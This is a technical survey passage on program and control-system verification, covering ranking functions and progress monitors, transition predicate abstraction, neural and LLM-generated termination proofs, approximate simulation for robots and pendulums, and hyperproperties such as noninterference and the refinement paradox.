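Sometimes the monitor has to track an expression instead of a variable. In another of Pnueli's examples, each pass through a loop subtracts 2 from y and then either adds 1 or leaves y unchanged. Since y can rise on every pass, a fairness condition on y would allow an endless run. Pnueli's monitor tracks y plus a correction, which is 1 just before the optional addition and 0 otherwise. The subtraction lowers this sum by 1. The next step leaves the sum unchanged if the program adds 1, and lowers it by 1 if not. The sum falls on every pass and never rises, so the fairness condition excludes the endless run.

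In *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction* (2000), Kesten and Pnueli proved that the method is sound and complete for all properties in linear temporal logic. *Verification by augmented abstraction* (Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi, 2001) gave a version in which the user supplies the negation of the property as an automaton. Pnueli later described this completeness as relative to deductive verification, in which a person proves the property with invariants and ranking functions. Whenever such a proof exists, it yields a monitor and a finite abstraction that also prove the property. The theorem does not provide a way to find a monitor without already having the proof.

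Pnueli asked whether the method is just deductive verification. He answered that users can often name the quantities that decrease but do not know how to combine them into one ranking function. In his program NESTED-LOOPS, x starts at any natural number. While x is positive, the program sets y to any natural number, counts y down to zero and then subtracts 1 from x. The user adds one monitor for x and one for y, and the model checker does the combining. If a run completes the outer loop infinitely often, it lowers x infinitely often without raising it. If a run stays in the inner loop forever, it does the same with y. The monitors' fairness conditions rule out both kinds of run, so the program terminates.

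An algorithm can then extract a single ranking function from the abstract model. It divides the reachable abstract states into strongly connected components, in which every state can reach every other, and numbers them so that steps between components always lead to a lower number. In each component that contains a loop, it finds a variable that falls but never rises, adds that variable to the rank, and deletes the steps into states where the variable has just fallen. It repeats this until no loops remain. For a slightly simplified NESTED-LOOPS, the result is:

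| Point in the program | Rank |
|---|---|
| Start | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| x has just received its first value | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| x has just fallen and is still positive | (1, x, 3, 0) |
| y has just received a value | (1, x, 2, 0) |
| y has just fallen and is still positive | (1, x, 1, y) |
| The inner loop has finished | (1, x, 0, 0) |
| The program has finished | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The smaller of two ranks is the one with the smaller number in the first position where they differ. Each step lowers the rank. For example, when the inner loop has finished and x falls from 4 to 3, the rank goes from (1, 4, 0, 0) to (1, 3, 3, 0).

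### Loops that are really spirals

If the user has left out a monitor, the abstract check fails and returns a run that ends in a loop. Pnueli's refinement method replays this run on the concrete program, with three possible outcomes:

- The replay gets stuck. The tool then splits a group of states, as in ordinary refinement.
- The replay completes the loop and returns to the same concrete state. The program can repeat the loop forever, so the counterexample is real.
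- The replay completes the loop but ends in a different concrete state of the same group. The abstract loop corresponds to a concrete spiral.

For a spiral in LOOP, the tool works out how one full round changes the variables and looks for an expression that decreases in every round but cannot decrease forever. It then adds a monitor for this expression and checks again. Splitting groups does not help here, because any finite set of groups leaves another loop.

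Suppose the user of NESTED-LOOPS monitors only y. The model checker finds an abstract loop that chooses a new y, counts it down and subtracts 1 from x. The new choice raises y in every round, so the loop is fair. Replaying one round from x = 4 and y = 0 gives x = 3 and y = 0. Every round lowers x by 1, so the tool adds a monitor for x, and the next check succeeds.

Some spirals are real violations, although Pnueli's lecture treats them all as spurious. For example, the program INCREASE runs forever without ever returning to an earlier state. Its abstract loop at "positive" corresponds to a spiral in which y goes from 1 to 2, then to 3, and so on. The tool can show that a spiral must end by finding a decreasing expression, but failing to find one doesn't settle whether the spiral can go on forever.

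### Abstracting pairs of states

Podelski and Rybalchenko's *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination* (2005) removed the need to design monitors by hand. Its method groups pairs of states instead of single states, where each pair is an earlier and a later state of the same run. Transition predicates, which are conditions such as "y is now smaller than before", define the groups.

For LOOP, two groups cover all such pairs. In the first, the program is at the top of the loop in both states, y is positive in the earlier state, and y is at least 1 lower in the later state. In the second, the program is at the top of the loop in the earlier state and has finished in the later one. These groups are the nodes of a graph whose edges show how a pair changes when the program takes one more step from the later state while the earlier state stays fixed. The first group has an edge to itself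 because another subtraction still leaves y lower than in the earlier state.

This loop does no harm because the method checks that each group is well-founded instead of looking for loops. A group is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence of states in which every consecutive pair belongs to the group. The first group passes because y cannot fall forever. The second passes because a finished program cannot be at the top of the loop.

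Checking each group separately is enough, even though a run could switch between groups. Suppose the program had an infinite run. Each pair of positions on it belongs to one of finitely many groups, so by Ramsey's theorem there is an infinite set of positions whose pairs all belong to the same group. The states at these positions form an infinite sequence that the group's well-foundedness rules out.

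A theorem prover computes the groups. For example, the predicates might be x ≥ 0, x′ ≤ x − 1, x′ = x and x′ ≥ x + 1, where x′ is the later value of x. The relation "x > 0 and x′ = x − 1" then becomes "x ≥ 0 and x′ ≤ x − 1", the conjunction of all predicates that follow from it. Checking whether a group is well-founded amounts to checking whether a single-loop program terminates. Podelski and Rybalchenko's prototype checked over 500 such loops in a couple of milliseconds.

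For general liveness properties, the method first reduces the question to whether all fair runs terminate. The graph's edges are labeled with the names of the program's statements, so the graph still shows which statements a run has executed. An algorithm uses these labels to find the groups that are compatible with the fairness assumptions, and only these groups have to be well-founded. The user still has to supply the predicates, and if they are too coarse, a group may fail the test even though the program terminates.

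### Fairness for any number of processes

Abstraction can also weaken a fairness assumption until it excludes no executions. Pnueli, Xu and Zuck (2002) encountered this problem in *Liveness with (0, 1, ∞)-Counter Abstraction*, which deals with protocols that have to work for any number of processes. Their abstract model records whether each program location has zero, one, or at least two processes. The model is finite, and one check covers every number of processes.

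In one example, each process is idle, waiting or in its critical section, and a shared variable admits one process at a time. Mutual exclusion is easy to check, because the counter for the critical section never reaches "two or more". To prove that waiting processes make progress, the engineer has to assume that no process stays in its critical section forever, meaning that each process i is outside it infinitely often.

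The standard recipe turns this into a condition on abstract states by accepting every abstract state that represents at least one concrete state with process i outside the critical section. The resulting condition requires only that some process is outside, which is true in every reachable state. The model therefore allows a run in which one process never leaves the critical section.

Pnueli and colleagues found a stronger condition that is still sound. If exactly one process is in its critical section both before and after a step, it must be the same process, because one process cannot leave and another enter in a single step. So if the counter stayed at "one" forever, the same process would stay in its critical section forever, which the original assumption forbids. The engineer can therefore require that the counter differs from "one" infinitely often. They give rules for deriving such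 conditions from the program text, and use the method on two mutual exclusion algorithms, Szymanski's and the Bakery algorithm. They also criticize the earlier work on progress monitors for giving no effective way to design one.

### Reducing liveness to safety

Armin Biere and colleagues showed in 2002 that a liveness check on a finite system can become a safety check. If a finite system violates a liveness property, it has a violating run that returns to an earlier state after meeting every fairness condition in between. A monitor can save one state, chosen at any time, and raise an error if the run returns to it after meeting all the conditions. If the monitor can never raise the error, the liveness property holds.

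On infinite systems this reasoning is unsound. INCREASE never visits the same state twice, so the monitor would never raise an error, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the program terminates. *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2018) points out a second problem. If a system can create new threads without limit, "every thread runs infinitely often" stands for infinitely many fairness conditions, and a fair run may have no finite part that meets them all. Looking for loops in a finite abstraction would be sound but usually useless, because the abstraction adds loops that the real system doesn't have.

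Padon and colleagues solved both problems by choosing a finite set D of objects separately for each run. Two states count as equal if they agree on the objects in D, and only fairness conditions about those objects matter. Since D is finite, its objects can be in only finitely many situations, so every infinite fair run must repeat a situation after meeting all the conditions about D. The monitor checks for such a repetition. The program's own steps stay exact, so the abstraction adds no spurious behaviour.

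A protocol in which threads take numbered tickets and enter the critical section in order illustrates this. Suppose a thread t takes a ticket and then waits forever. Let D contain all threads that have run and all tickets handed out so far. One of these threads holds the ticket whose turn it is. Whenever every thread in D has run again, that thread has moved forward, so the state within D has changed. It can never return to an earlier state, because the tickets in D are used up one after another. The monitor therefore never raises an error, and t eventually enters. Threads that arrive later do not affect this argument, however many there are.

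The engineer now needs only an invariant, not a ranking function, to prove that the error is unreachable. The method is sound but incomplete, and it fails on some natural examples where progress can take an unlimited number of steps after the choice of D. For these, Padon and colleagues let the user divide the program's steps into nested levels and prove termination level by level. They produced the first machine-checked liveness proofs of TLB Shootdown, which keeps processors' records of memory addresses consistent, and Stoppable Paxos, which lets a group of computers agree on a sequence of commands and then stop.

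### Neural networks as ranking functions

Recent work has returned to ranking functions, now using neural networks trained to represent them. Because a ranking function can take unlimited values, the counting argument against finite models does not apply to it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, notes that this approach also avoids building a finite abstraction, which can be too large to store. A learning algorithm generates a function from sample data, and a solver checks it against the full model of the system. If the check fails, the counterexample is added to the training data. A training error can slow the search, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the solver covers all states.

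For LTL, the method relies on a theorem by Moshe Vardi. The engineer combines the system with an automaton that detects violations of the property. Some combined states are marked as accepting, and a run violates the property exactly when the automaton can process it while visiting accepting states infinitely often. If a function V assigns a natural number to each combined state, never rises along a step, and falls on every step from an accepting state, then each run can visit accepting states only finitely often, so the property holds. For "LOOP eventually finishes", V = y is enough. In *Verification of model-checking techniques in Lean*, Kuhn (2026) formalized Vardi's result in the proof checker Lean for finite and infinite systems, and extended the formalization to neural ranking functions.

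In *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert trained networks to prove that Java programs terminate. On two sets with 110 programs in total, they proved termination for about 77% on average. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extended the idea to LTL properties of hardware. They trained each network on random runs of a circuit until the network satisfied the conditions on V for every sampled step, and then had a solver check all possible steps. In tests on 194 tasks with time limits under five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic model checker ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial model checker.

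That method requires V to fall even at states the circuit can never reach, which may be impossible. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a counter that starts at 0 and must keep signal a on until it reaches 60 and turns on signal b. The combined system contains a loop of accepting states that represents a violation. The circuit never enters this loop, but V cannot keep falling around it forever.

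Their solution uses one network, with output V, as both invariant and ranking function. V must be at most a chosen threshold κ at every initial state. A step from any state with V ≤ κ must not raise V, and must lower it by at least 1 if that state is accepting. The states with V ≤ κ then form an invariant, because no step leads out of them. The network can give the endless loop a value above κ.

They also replaced ordinary training with a constraint solver that calculates suitable weights. On properties that need both an invariant and a ranking function, the method was faster than the leading model checkers on 61% of tasks and at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. It was not faster on pure safety properties, where all the tools solved 80% of the tasks in under a second.

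Language models can propose ranking functions too. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write one as assertions inside a C program. Their tool, RAINFALL, checks that the model has not altered the program, that the assertions cover every condition for a ranking function, and that they hold on all runs. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

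One example repeats x := x − y and then y := y + 1 while x is positive. If y starts negative, x rises at first, and no single linear function of x and y is a ranking function for the loop. For example, −y falls on every pass but can become negative while the loop is still running. The model first proposed the pair (−y, x − 2), in which −y is meant to fall until it is negative and x − 2 is meant to fall after that. The verifier found that at x = 1 and y = 1 both are already negative, although the loop is still running. The model then corrected the pair to (−y, x), which the verifier accepted.

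RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category in a 2026 software verification competition, proved 311, and the two tools together proved 346. RAINFALL failed on nine programs in one of the two benchmark sets. For three of them, the model had found a valid ranking function, but the verifier timed out after 60 seconds.

A ranking function can also serve as public evidence about a secret system. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), a company publishes a property and a ranking function but hides the system's initial states and steps. The ranking function determines which steps would break the conditions on V, and an outsider can verify from a cryptographic proof that the hidden system has no such step. Within two hours, the paper's general method handled systems with about 4,000 states, and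 a method for programs built from linear conditions and updates handled about two million. The cryptographic proof reveals nothing about the system, but the published ranking function might. The paper leaves open how to choose one that reveals little.

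## Approximate simulation for continuous systems, from 2007

A physical robot's position and speed are real numbers, so the robot has infinitely many states even in a small room. In 1994 Rajeev Alur and David Dill found finite models for timed automata, which are programs that measure time with clocks. Researchers have since found finite bisimulation quotients for other continuous systems, but such systems remain exceptions. Exact relations also require related states to have identical labels, so if the label is the measured position, two states whose positions differ by a micrometre are unrelated.

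Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed this requirement. They give each state an observation, such as a position, and measure the distance between observations. A relation R between the states of two systems is an ε-approximate simulation of system 1 by system 2 if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

- The observations of s and t are at most ε apart.
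- If s can step to s′, then t can make a step of the same kind (for example, one that takes the same time) to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R.

As before, every initial state of system 1 must be related to some initial state of system 2. An ε-approximate bisimulation also meets the second condition with the systems swapped. When ε = 0, these relations are exact simulation and bisimulation.

Matched runs stay within ε of each other forever, so the error does not build up over time as small errors in probabilities can. However, the error bounds add along a chain of models. If one model is within 0.2 m of the real robot and a simpler model is within 0.1 m of the first, the simpler one is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 m of the robot.

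To find such a relation, an engineer can look for a simulation function V(s, t). V must be at least as large as the distance between the two observations, and system 2 must always have a response to system 1 that keeps V from increasing. The pairs with V ≤ ε then form an ε-approximate simulation. Control engineers use similar functions, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a system is stable.

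### Shrinking and enlarging regions

Suppose a model simulates the real robot with ε = 0.2 m, and every run of the model stays at least 0.5 m from a wall. Every real run stays within 0.2 m of some model run, so the real robot stays at least 0.3 m from the wall. To prove a clearance of 0.4 m, the engineer would have to show that the model stays at least 0.6 m away.

The same idea works for other temporal properties, including liveness. The engineer moves all negations inward to the basic facts, shrinks each region the robot should be in by ε, and enlarges each region it should avoid by ε. If every run of the model satisfies the adjusted formula, the real robot satisfies the original one. For example, suppose ε is 0.2 m and a round loading area has a radius of 1 m. If every model run eventually comes within 0.8 m of the centre, every real run eventually enters the area. But a bay 0.3 m wide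 shrinks to nothing at the same ε, so this model cannot be used to prove that the robot reaches it.

With an approximate bisimulation, existential properties carry over in the same way. If some model run comes within 0.5 m of the wall, some real run comes within 0.7 m, so the real system violates the requirement "always stay 0.8 m away".

*Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, uses this method to plan a robot's route. The model can change its velocity instantly, while the real robot can only accelerate. The planner chooses a run of the model and the real robot has to follow it, so here the robot must simulate the model. They proved that if the robot can accelerate hard enough, the distance in metres between the two never exceeds twice the model's top speed in metres per second. For a model limited to 0.1 m/s, the distance is at most 0.2 m,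 and an acceleration of 0.15 m/s² is enough.

In their example, the robot must visit three areas in order, then return to its starting area and stay there while avoiding two of the others. With an error bound of just over 1 unit in a workspace about 100 units long, they adjusted the areas and divided the remaining space into 40 cells. They then searched for a route in a graph of 205 states.

Approximation can also reduce the number of variables. Girard and Pappas checked whether a system with 100 variables could reach an unsafe region. Computing its reachable states directly took 51 seconds. With a six-variable model, the computation took less than a second, but the error was too large to tell whether the system was safe. With a ten-variable model, it took about four seconds and proved the system safe. A system that stays further from the unsafe region can be checked with a coarser model.

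### Finite models of stable systems

The reduced models still have infinitely many states. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) studied incrementally stable systems, in which any two runs with the same inputs approach each other, wherever they start. They showed that, for any ε > 0, every such system is ε-approximately bisimilar to a model whose states form a grid, and that the grid is finite if the state space is bounded.

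The model moves in steps of a fixed duration τ. From each grid point, the engineer calculates where each of a selected set of inputs would take the system after time τ, and rounds the result to the nearest grid point. If the grid spacing is η, the model has precision ε whenever

(what remains of a distance ε after time τ) + (error from the choice of inputs) + η/2 ≤ ε.

The real state and its grid point start a step at most ε apart. Stability brings them closer together, so they can still be within ε of each other after selecting inputs and rounding add new errors.

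Pola and colleagues applied this to a pendulum with friction, limiting its angle and angular velocity to between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.25, τ = 2 seconds and η = 0.4, the three terms are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2. The grid has 5 × 5 = 25 points, and the model allows 20,001 torques at each. Searching this model produced a controller that switches the pendulum between two periodic motions, with an error of at most 0.25 at the end of each step.

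Stability is close to necessary. If a system has one variable x that grows at a rate equal to its own value, the distance between any two runs is multiplied by about 2.7 every second. A grid has only countably many points, so some point must represent two different starting values. If those values are 1 mm apart, the runs from them are 0.403 m apart after six seconds, and no single model state can be within 0.2 m of both. Since the distance keeps growing, a larger ε or a finer grid only delays the failure.

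For unstable systems, engineers can still build abstract models that over-approximate the real system. Any controller they find for such a model also works on the real system, but failing to find one does not prove that no controller exists for the real system.

### Controllers against a hostile environment

A controller designed using a model also has to cope with wind, other vehicles and anything else it does not control. Ordinary bisimulation is not enough for this, because it does not distinguish the controller's choices from the environment's effects. Suppose a real robot has one action, "go", after which the wind determines whether the robot reaches its goal or crashes. In the model, the controller has two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a crash. Both systems can make the same steps, so they are bisimilar, but the controller can guarantee reaching the goal only in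 the model.

*Alternating refinement relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) introduced alternating simulation for such games. For a controller, a real state s and a related model state t must meet this condition: for every action the controller can take at t, it has an action at s such that every next state s′ the environment can choose is related to some possible outcome t′ of the model's action. The two robots fail this test because the real action "go" may lead to a crash, which is not a possible outcome of the model's safe action.

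The corresponding logic is ATL, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, defined. It replaces "on all runs" and "on some run" with "these players have a strategy that guarantees". Alternating simulation preserves what the controller can guarantee:

| Claim | Does it carry over from the model to the real system? |
|---|---|
| The controller can guarantee φ | yes, including when φ is a liveness property |
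| No controller can guarantee φ | no, only from the real system to the model |
| φ holds whatever the controller does | no, because the real system may offer more actions |
| φ holds on some run | no, because the real environment may have fewer choices |

The first row assumes that the systems cannot get stuck. In the approximate version, related states may differ by ε, so the regions in φ need the same adjustment as before. *Alternating refinement relations* also shows that alternating simulation, like ordinary simulation, can be checked in polynomial time. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) proves that incrementally stable systems with disturbances have models that are approximately bisimilar to them in this stronger, alternating sense.

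The real controller may need to know more than which group the state is in, as with the two corridors whose safer sides were swapped. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (Liu, 2018) shows that alternating simulation can hold even when different states in a group need different actions. Liu therefore requires one real action to work for every state in the group.

Liu also showed that, even without stability, there is a finite model between the real system and a slightly disturbed version of it, however small the disturbance. If some controller can achieve a task despite the disturbance, the model yields a controller for the real system. If the task can be achieved only without any disturbance, the question remains undecided. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) starts from a controller designed without disturbances and calculates how large a disturbance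 that controller can tolerate. This limit depends on whether the task is to stay in a region, reach it, eventually stay there or keep returning to it.

### Between two measurements

The guarantee for the pendulum covers only the end of each two-second step. Suppose a robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s and is 0.3 m from a wall at two measurements taken two seconds apart. It can travel 1 m in between, which is enough to hit the wall and come back. A margin of more than 0.5 m at every measurement rules this out, because the robot is never more than one second from the nearest measurement.

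A margin may not be enough for properties about the order of events. "Stay out of area A until you have visited area B" depends on which area the robot enters first, and both entries may fall between the same two measurements. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, record whether each basic fact is true throughout an interval, only at its start, only at its end or never. They translate LTL formulas without X into automata that read these records.

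The method assumes that within one interval, the system crosses at most one region's border, and crosses it at most once. A short enough interval guarantees the first condition if the borders of different regions are far enough apart and the system's speed is bounded. The second condition needs a separate proof that the system cannot quickly return across the same border. When both conditions hold, a positive answer is certain to be correct, even for unstable systems.

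### Complete abstractions of monotone systems

In a monotone system, raising the state, the input or the disturbance never lowers the next state. Heating is an example, since a room that starts warmer or has its heater turned up does not end up colder. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) build two finite models of such a system. Any controller for the first yields one for the real system. If the second has no controller, neither does the real system.

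Both answers are certain when the equations of the system are known. If the first model has no controller but the second has one, the question stays open. The engineer can then use a finer grid to make the gap between the models as small as desired. According to Saoud and colleagues, complete abstractions previously existed only for incrementally stable systems. The new method applies to tasks where lowering an acceptable run always gives another acceptable run. This includes "never exceed 25 degrees" but not "stay between 20 and 25 degrees", since a lowered run can fall below 20.

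### Abstractions from data

Often nobody has accurate equations for the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use recorded behaviour instead, and divides their guarantees into three kinds.

Some methods use a known structure, such as monotonicity. If a room at 22 degrees reached 24 with the heater on medium, then under the same conditions a cooler room with the heater on medium or low reaches at most 24. This is certain if the system is monotone and the measurement is exact. Saoud and colleagues also construct their two models from data and control how far these are from the models built from equations, with deterministic guarantees in some cases and probabilistic ones in others.

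Others, like Nazeri and colleagues, rely on a limit on how much the next state can change when the current state changes. Suppose a difference of 1 cm now causes a difference of at most 2 cm after one step. If every state is within 5 cm of a recorded one, the engineer knows every next state to within 10 cm. This is also certain for a system without randomness if the limit is correct. If the engineer estimates the limit from the same data, the result is only as reliable as the estimate.

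Statistical guarantees require less knowledge of the system but hold only with a stated confidence. Suppose an engineer fixes a model and then draws 4,603 real steps at random, and the model allows all of them. With 99% confidence, the model allows at least 99.9% of steps drawn in the same way. It may still miss one step in a thousand, so a long run could well contain a step the model does not allow. The controller may also take the system to states that were rare in the random sample. A property proved on this model may therefore fail on the real system, even though the proof is correct.

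### Growth with dimension

The number of grid cells is the product of the numbers of cells along each axis, so it grows exponentially with the number of state variables:

| State variables | 5 cells per axis | 10 cells per axis | 20 cells per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 6, such as position and velocity in space | 15,625 | 1 million | 64 million |
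| 12, such as a quadcopter's position, orientation and their rates of change | 244 million | 1 trillion | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At a million cells per second, going through the last grid once would take about 130 years. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the pendulum and by 4,096 for the quadcopter.

Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *S^3*, keep the number of cells fixed and move their boundaries. They assume a known controller, which may be a neural network. Every grid they consider gives an over-approximation, so safety proofs remain valid while an optimizer searches for boundaries that bring the model's spurious behaviour closer to the real system's.

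Barrier certificates also avoid the growth in cells, because they don't need a grid. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that works like the neural invariants of Giacobbe and colleagues, with every unsafe state above the threshold. Samari and colleagues explain that barrier certificates are often too restrictive for properties such as "return to the dock infinitely often", because their conditions cover only a state and its immediate successors. Closure certificates, introduced in 2024, instead assign values to pairs of states, much as Podelski and Rybalchenko's method groups pairs of states to prove termination.

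## Properties that compare several runs, from 2008

LTL and CTL* formulas describe one run at a time, but some requirements compare runs. For example, noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that what ordinary users observe does not depend on what users with access to secrets do. A single run in which a program outputs 1 cannot show a violation, because one also has to know what the program could have output if the secret had been different. Requirements that an AI system be robust to small changes in its input, or treat people equally, also compare runs.

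Some requirements compare several runs, such as the requirement that every public behaviour be possible together with every secret input. McLean (1994) showed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* that no set of allowed runs can express such a requirement. A system that can produce all conceivable runs meets it, so the set would have to contain all runs, and every system would then meet the requirement. But a system that copies its secret input to a public output violates it.

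### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, the full version of a 2008 conference paper, define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. A system has a hyperproperty if the system's set of runs is a member of it. An ordinary property P, which is a set of runs, corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is also a hyperproperty, although no single slow run violates it.

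The division into safety and liveness also moves up one level:

- If a system violates a safety hyperproperty, finitely many finite beginnings of its runs are enough to prove it. Every other system with runs that start in these ways violates the hyperproperty too.
- For a liveness hyperproperty, any finite collection of finite beginnings can be extended to a set of runs that has it.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. The bound on the mean response time is a liveness hyperproperty, because adding a run with enough quick responses can always bring the mean within the bound.

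Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula and marks each basic fact with the run it refers to. For a program with one public input bit and one public output bit, the following formula requires any two runs that start with the same public input to have the same public outputs:

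∀π ∀π′. (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)

This is observational determinism, a safety hyperproperty that two runs are enough to violate. It forbids random public outputs even if they are unrelated to the secret. Generalized noninterference, introduced by Daryl McCullough, allows such outputs. It has the form ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ and requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. It is a liveness hyperproperty because adding the missing runs always repairs a violation.

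CTL* also has quantifiers over runs, but only one run is in scope at a time, so a formula cannot compare two. Making a logic more expressive about single runs does not make such comparisons possible. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) points out that even an extension of LTL that captures all regular properties of runs cannot express hyperproperties.

### Which hyperproperties carry over

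An over-approximation can produce every sequence of labels that the concrete system can, provided the system cannot get stuck. Each pair of concrete runs therefore has a matching pair of abstract runs. If a formula whose only quantifiers are an initial ∀π ∀π′ is true of the abstract model, it is also true of the concrete system. Formulas with only ∃ quantifiers carry over from the concrete system to the abstract model, as ECTL* formulas do. Formulas that mix ∀ and ∃, such as generalized noninterference, generally carry over in neither direction.

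Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty "subset-closed" if it still holds after runs are removed from any set that satisfies it. They proved that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. If a smaller set of runs contains the finite beginnings that prove a violation, the larger set contains them too. Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because removing the third run that it requires can make a secure system insecure.

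The labels must also record everything the observer can see. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to 0. Its public outputs are always the same, but an observer with a clock can infer the secret from the running time. This leak does not show up in an abstract model that leaves out repeated labels.

Even a formula with only ∀ can be true of the real system but fail in the abstract model. The delivery robot has only one run from its start, so the property "any two runs dock at the same times" holds. It fails in the robot's abstract model because one run docks after two steps and another stays in "high" forever. This difference is spurious and comes from merging the high charges.

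Abstracting pairs of states avoids this. Suppose two copies of the robot start in the same state, and an engineer groups pairs of states by whether the copies are in the same state and whether each is docked. Copies in the same state always move to the same next state, so only two groups are reachable: "same state, both away" and "same state, both docked". The copies dock at the same times in this model, which proves that any two runs of the real robot do too.

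The method works for every k-safety hyperproperty, meaning a safety hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with at most k runs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a system has such a hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property, so verifiers can use invariants and simulations as before. Some safety hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. For example, suppose a system can split a secret into any number of shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. No fixed number of copies is enough to check that the system never outputs all the shares across its runs.

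### The refinement paradox

Suppose a program holds a secret bit h and outputs a bit that it chooses arbitrarily. An implementation of this program always outputs h:

| Secret h | Possible outputs of the program | Possible outputs of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The program satisfies generalized noninterference, because every secret can occur with every output. The implementation has two of the program's four runs, so the program over-approximates it. Yet anyone who sees the implementation's output knows the secret. The implementation violates generalized noninterference because the property requires a run with the secret 0 and the output 1, which the implementation lacks.

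Security researchers call this the refinement paradox. Refinement is the step from a specification to a more detailed program, and it is supposed to preserve what has already been proved. McLean credits McCullough with noticing the problem earlier, and Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) described it as known. It arises because a choice in a specification leaves the programmer free to implement either option, while secrecy can depend on that same choice to keep an observer uncertain. A programmer who implements only one option may remove the uncertainty.

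It is debatable whether the original program was secure. Clarkson and Schneider's version can output 0, 1 or h, which gives the same four runs. According to *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, Bill Roscoe thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. Clarkson and Schneider reply that such choices are useful in a model because they can represent a scheduler or unknown probabilities.

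But a model of this kind shows only which outcomes are possible. If the program picks 0, 1 or h with equal probability, its output equals h two times out of three, so an observer can guess the secret better than by chance. Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by requiring each sequence of public events to have the same probability from any two starting states that look alike to the observer.

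### Two kinds of repair

One solution is to prove a stronger property that refinement does preserve, such as observational determinism. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the 8,830 lines of C in an operating-system kernel. Their form of noninterference excludes any nondeterminism that an observer could see, so they could prove it for an abstract specification and transfer the result to the code. The drawback is that the specification cannot leave open any choice visible to an observer.

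The other solution is to allow fewer refinements. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, records the set of values that the observer cannot rule out for the secret, and calls it the shadow. For every outcome of the implementation, with visible value v, secret h and shadow H, the specification must have an outcome with the same v and h and a shadow contained in H. An observer of the implementation then never knows more than an observer of the specification could have.

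If a specification sets v to 0 or 1 in a single hidden step, the shadow of h remains {0, 1}. Setting v to h would shrink the shadow to {0} or {1}, so that refinement is not allowed. But if the specification has three branches, which set v to 0, 1 and h, Morgan assumes that the observer can see which branch the program takes. The third branch then reveals h, so the specification itself is insecure, as Roscoe's remark suggests.

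*A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (2022) applies a similar rule to a separation kernel, which isolates programs running on the same machine. The rule also covers refinements that add new variables, because these may give the observer something new to see.

### Schedulers as adversaries

A similar problem affects programs whose threads share an object, such as a register or a stack. Programmers like to reason as if each operation on the object were atomic, meaning it happens in a single instant. They usually accept an implementation if every run of a program that uses it looks like some run of the same program with an atomic object.

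Ben Shimon, Lahav and Shoham (2024), in *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications*, show how this can fail. One thread writes 1 and then 2 to a register, then tosses a coin whose result a is 1 or 2. Another thread reads the register into b. An atomic read happens either before the toss, when b cannot depend on the coin, or after it, when b is always 2, so the probability that a = b is at most 1/2.

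Now suppose that the read operation loads the value twice and may return either result. A hostile scheduler, which controls the order of steps and the object's internal choices, can force a = b:

1. It places the first load after the write of 1 and the second after the write of 2.
2. It lets the other thread toss the coin.
3. It makes the read return the value that matches the coin.

Each of the two resulting runs is also possible with an atomic register, but no single scheduler of that register can produce both, one for each result of the coin.

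Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, defined a stricter relation, strong observational refinement, that excludes such implementations. For every scheduler of the implementation, some scheduler of the abstract object must produce exactly the same set of observable runs, whatever program uses the object. The schedulers are deterministic, so the only choices left open are the program's own, such as coin tosses.

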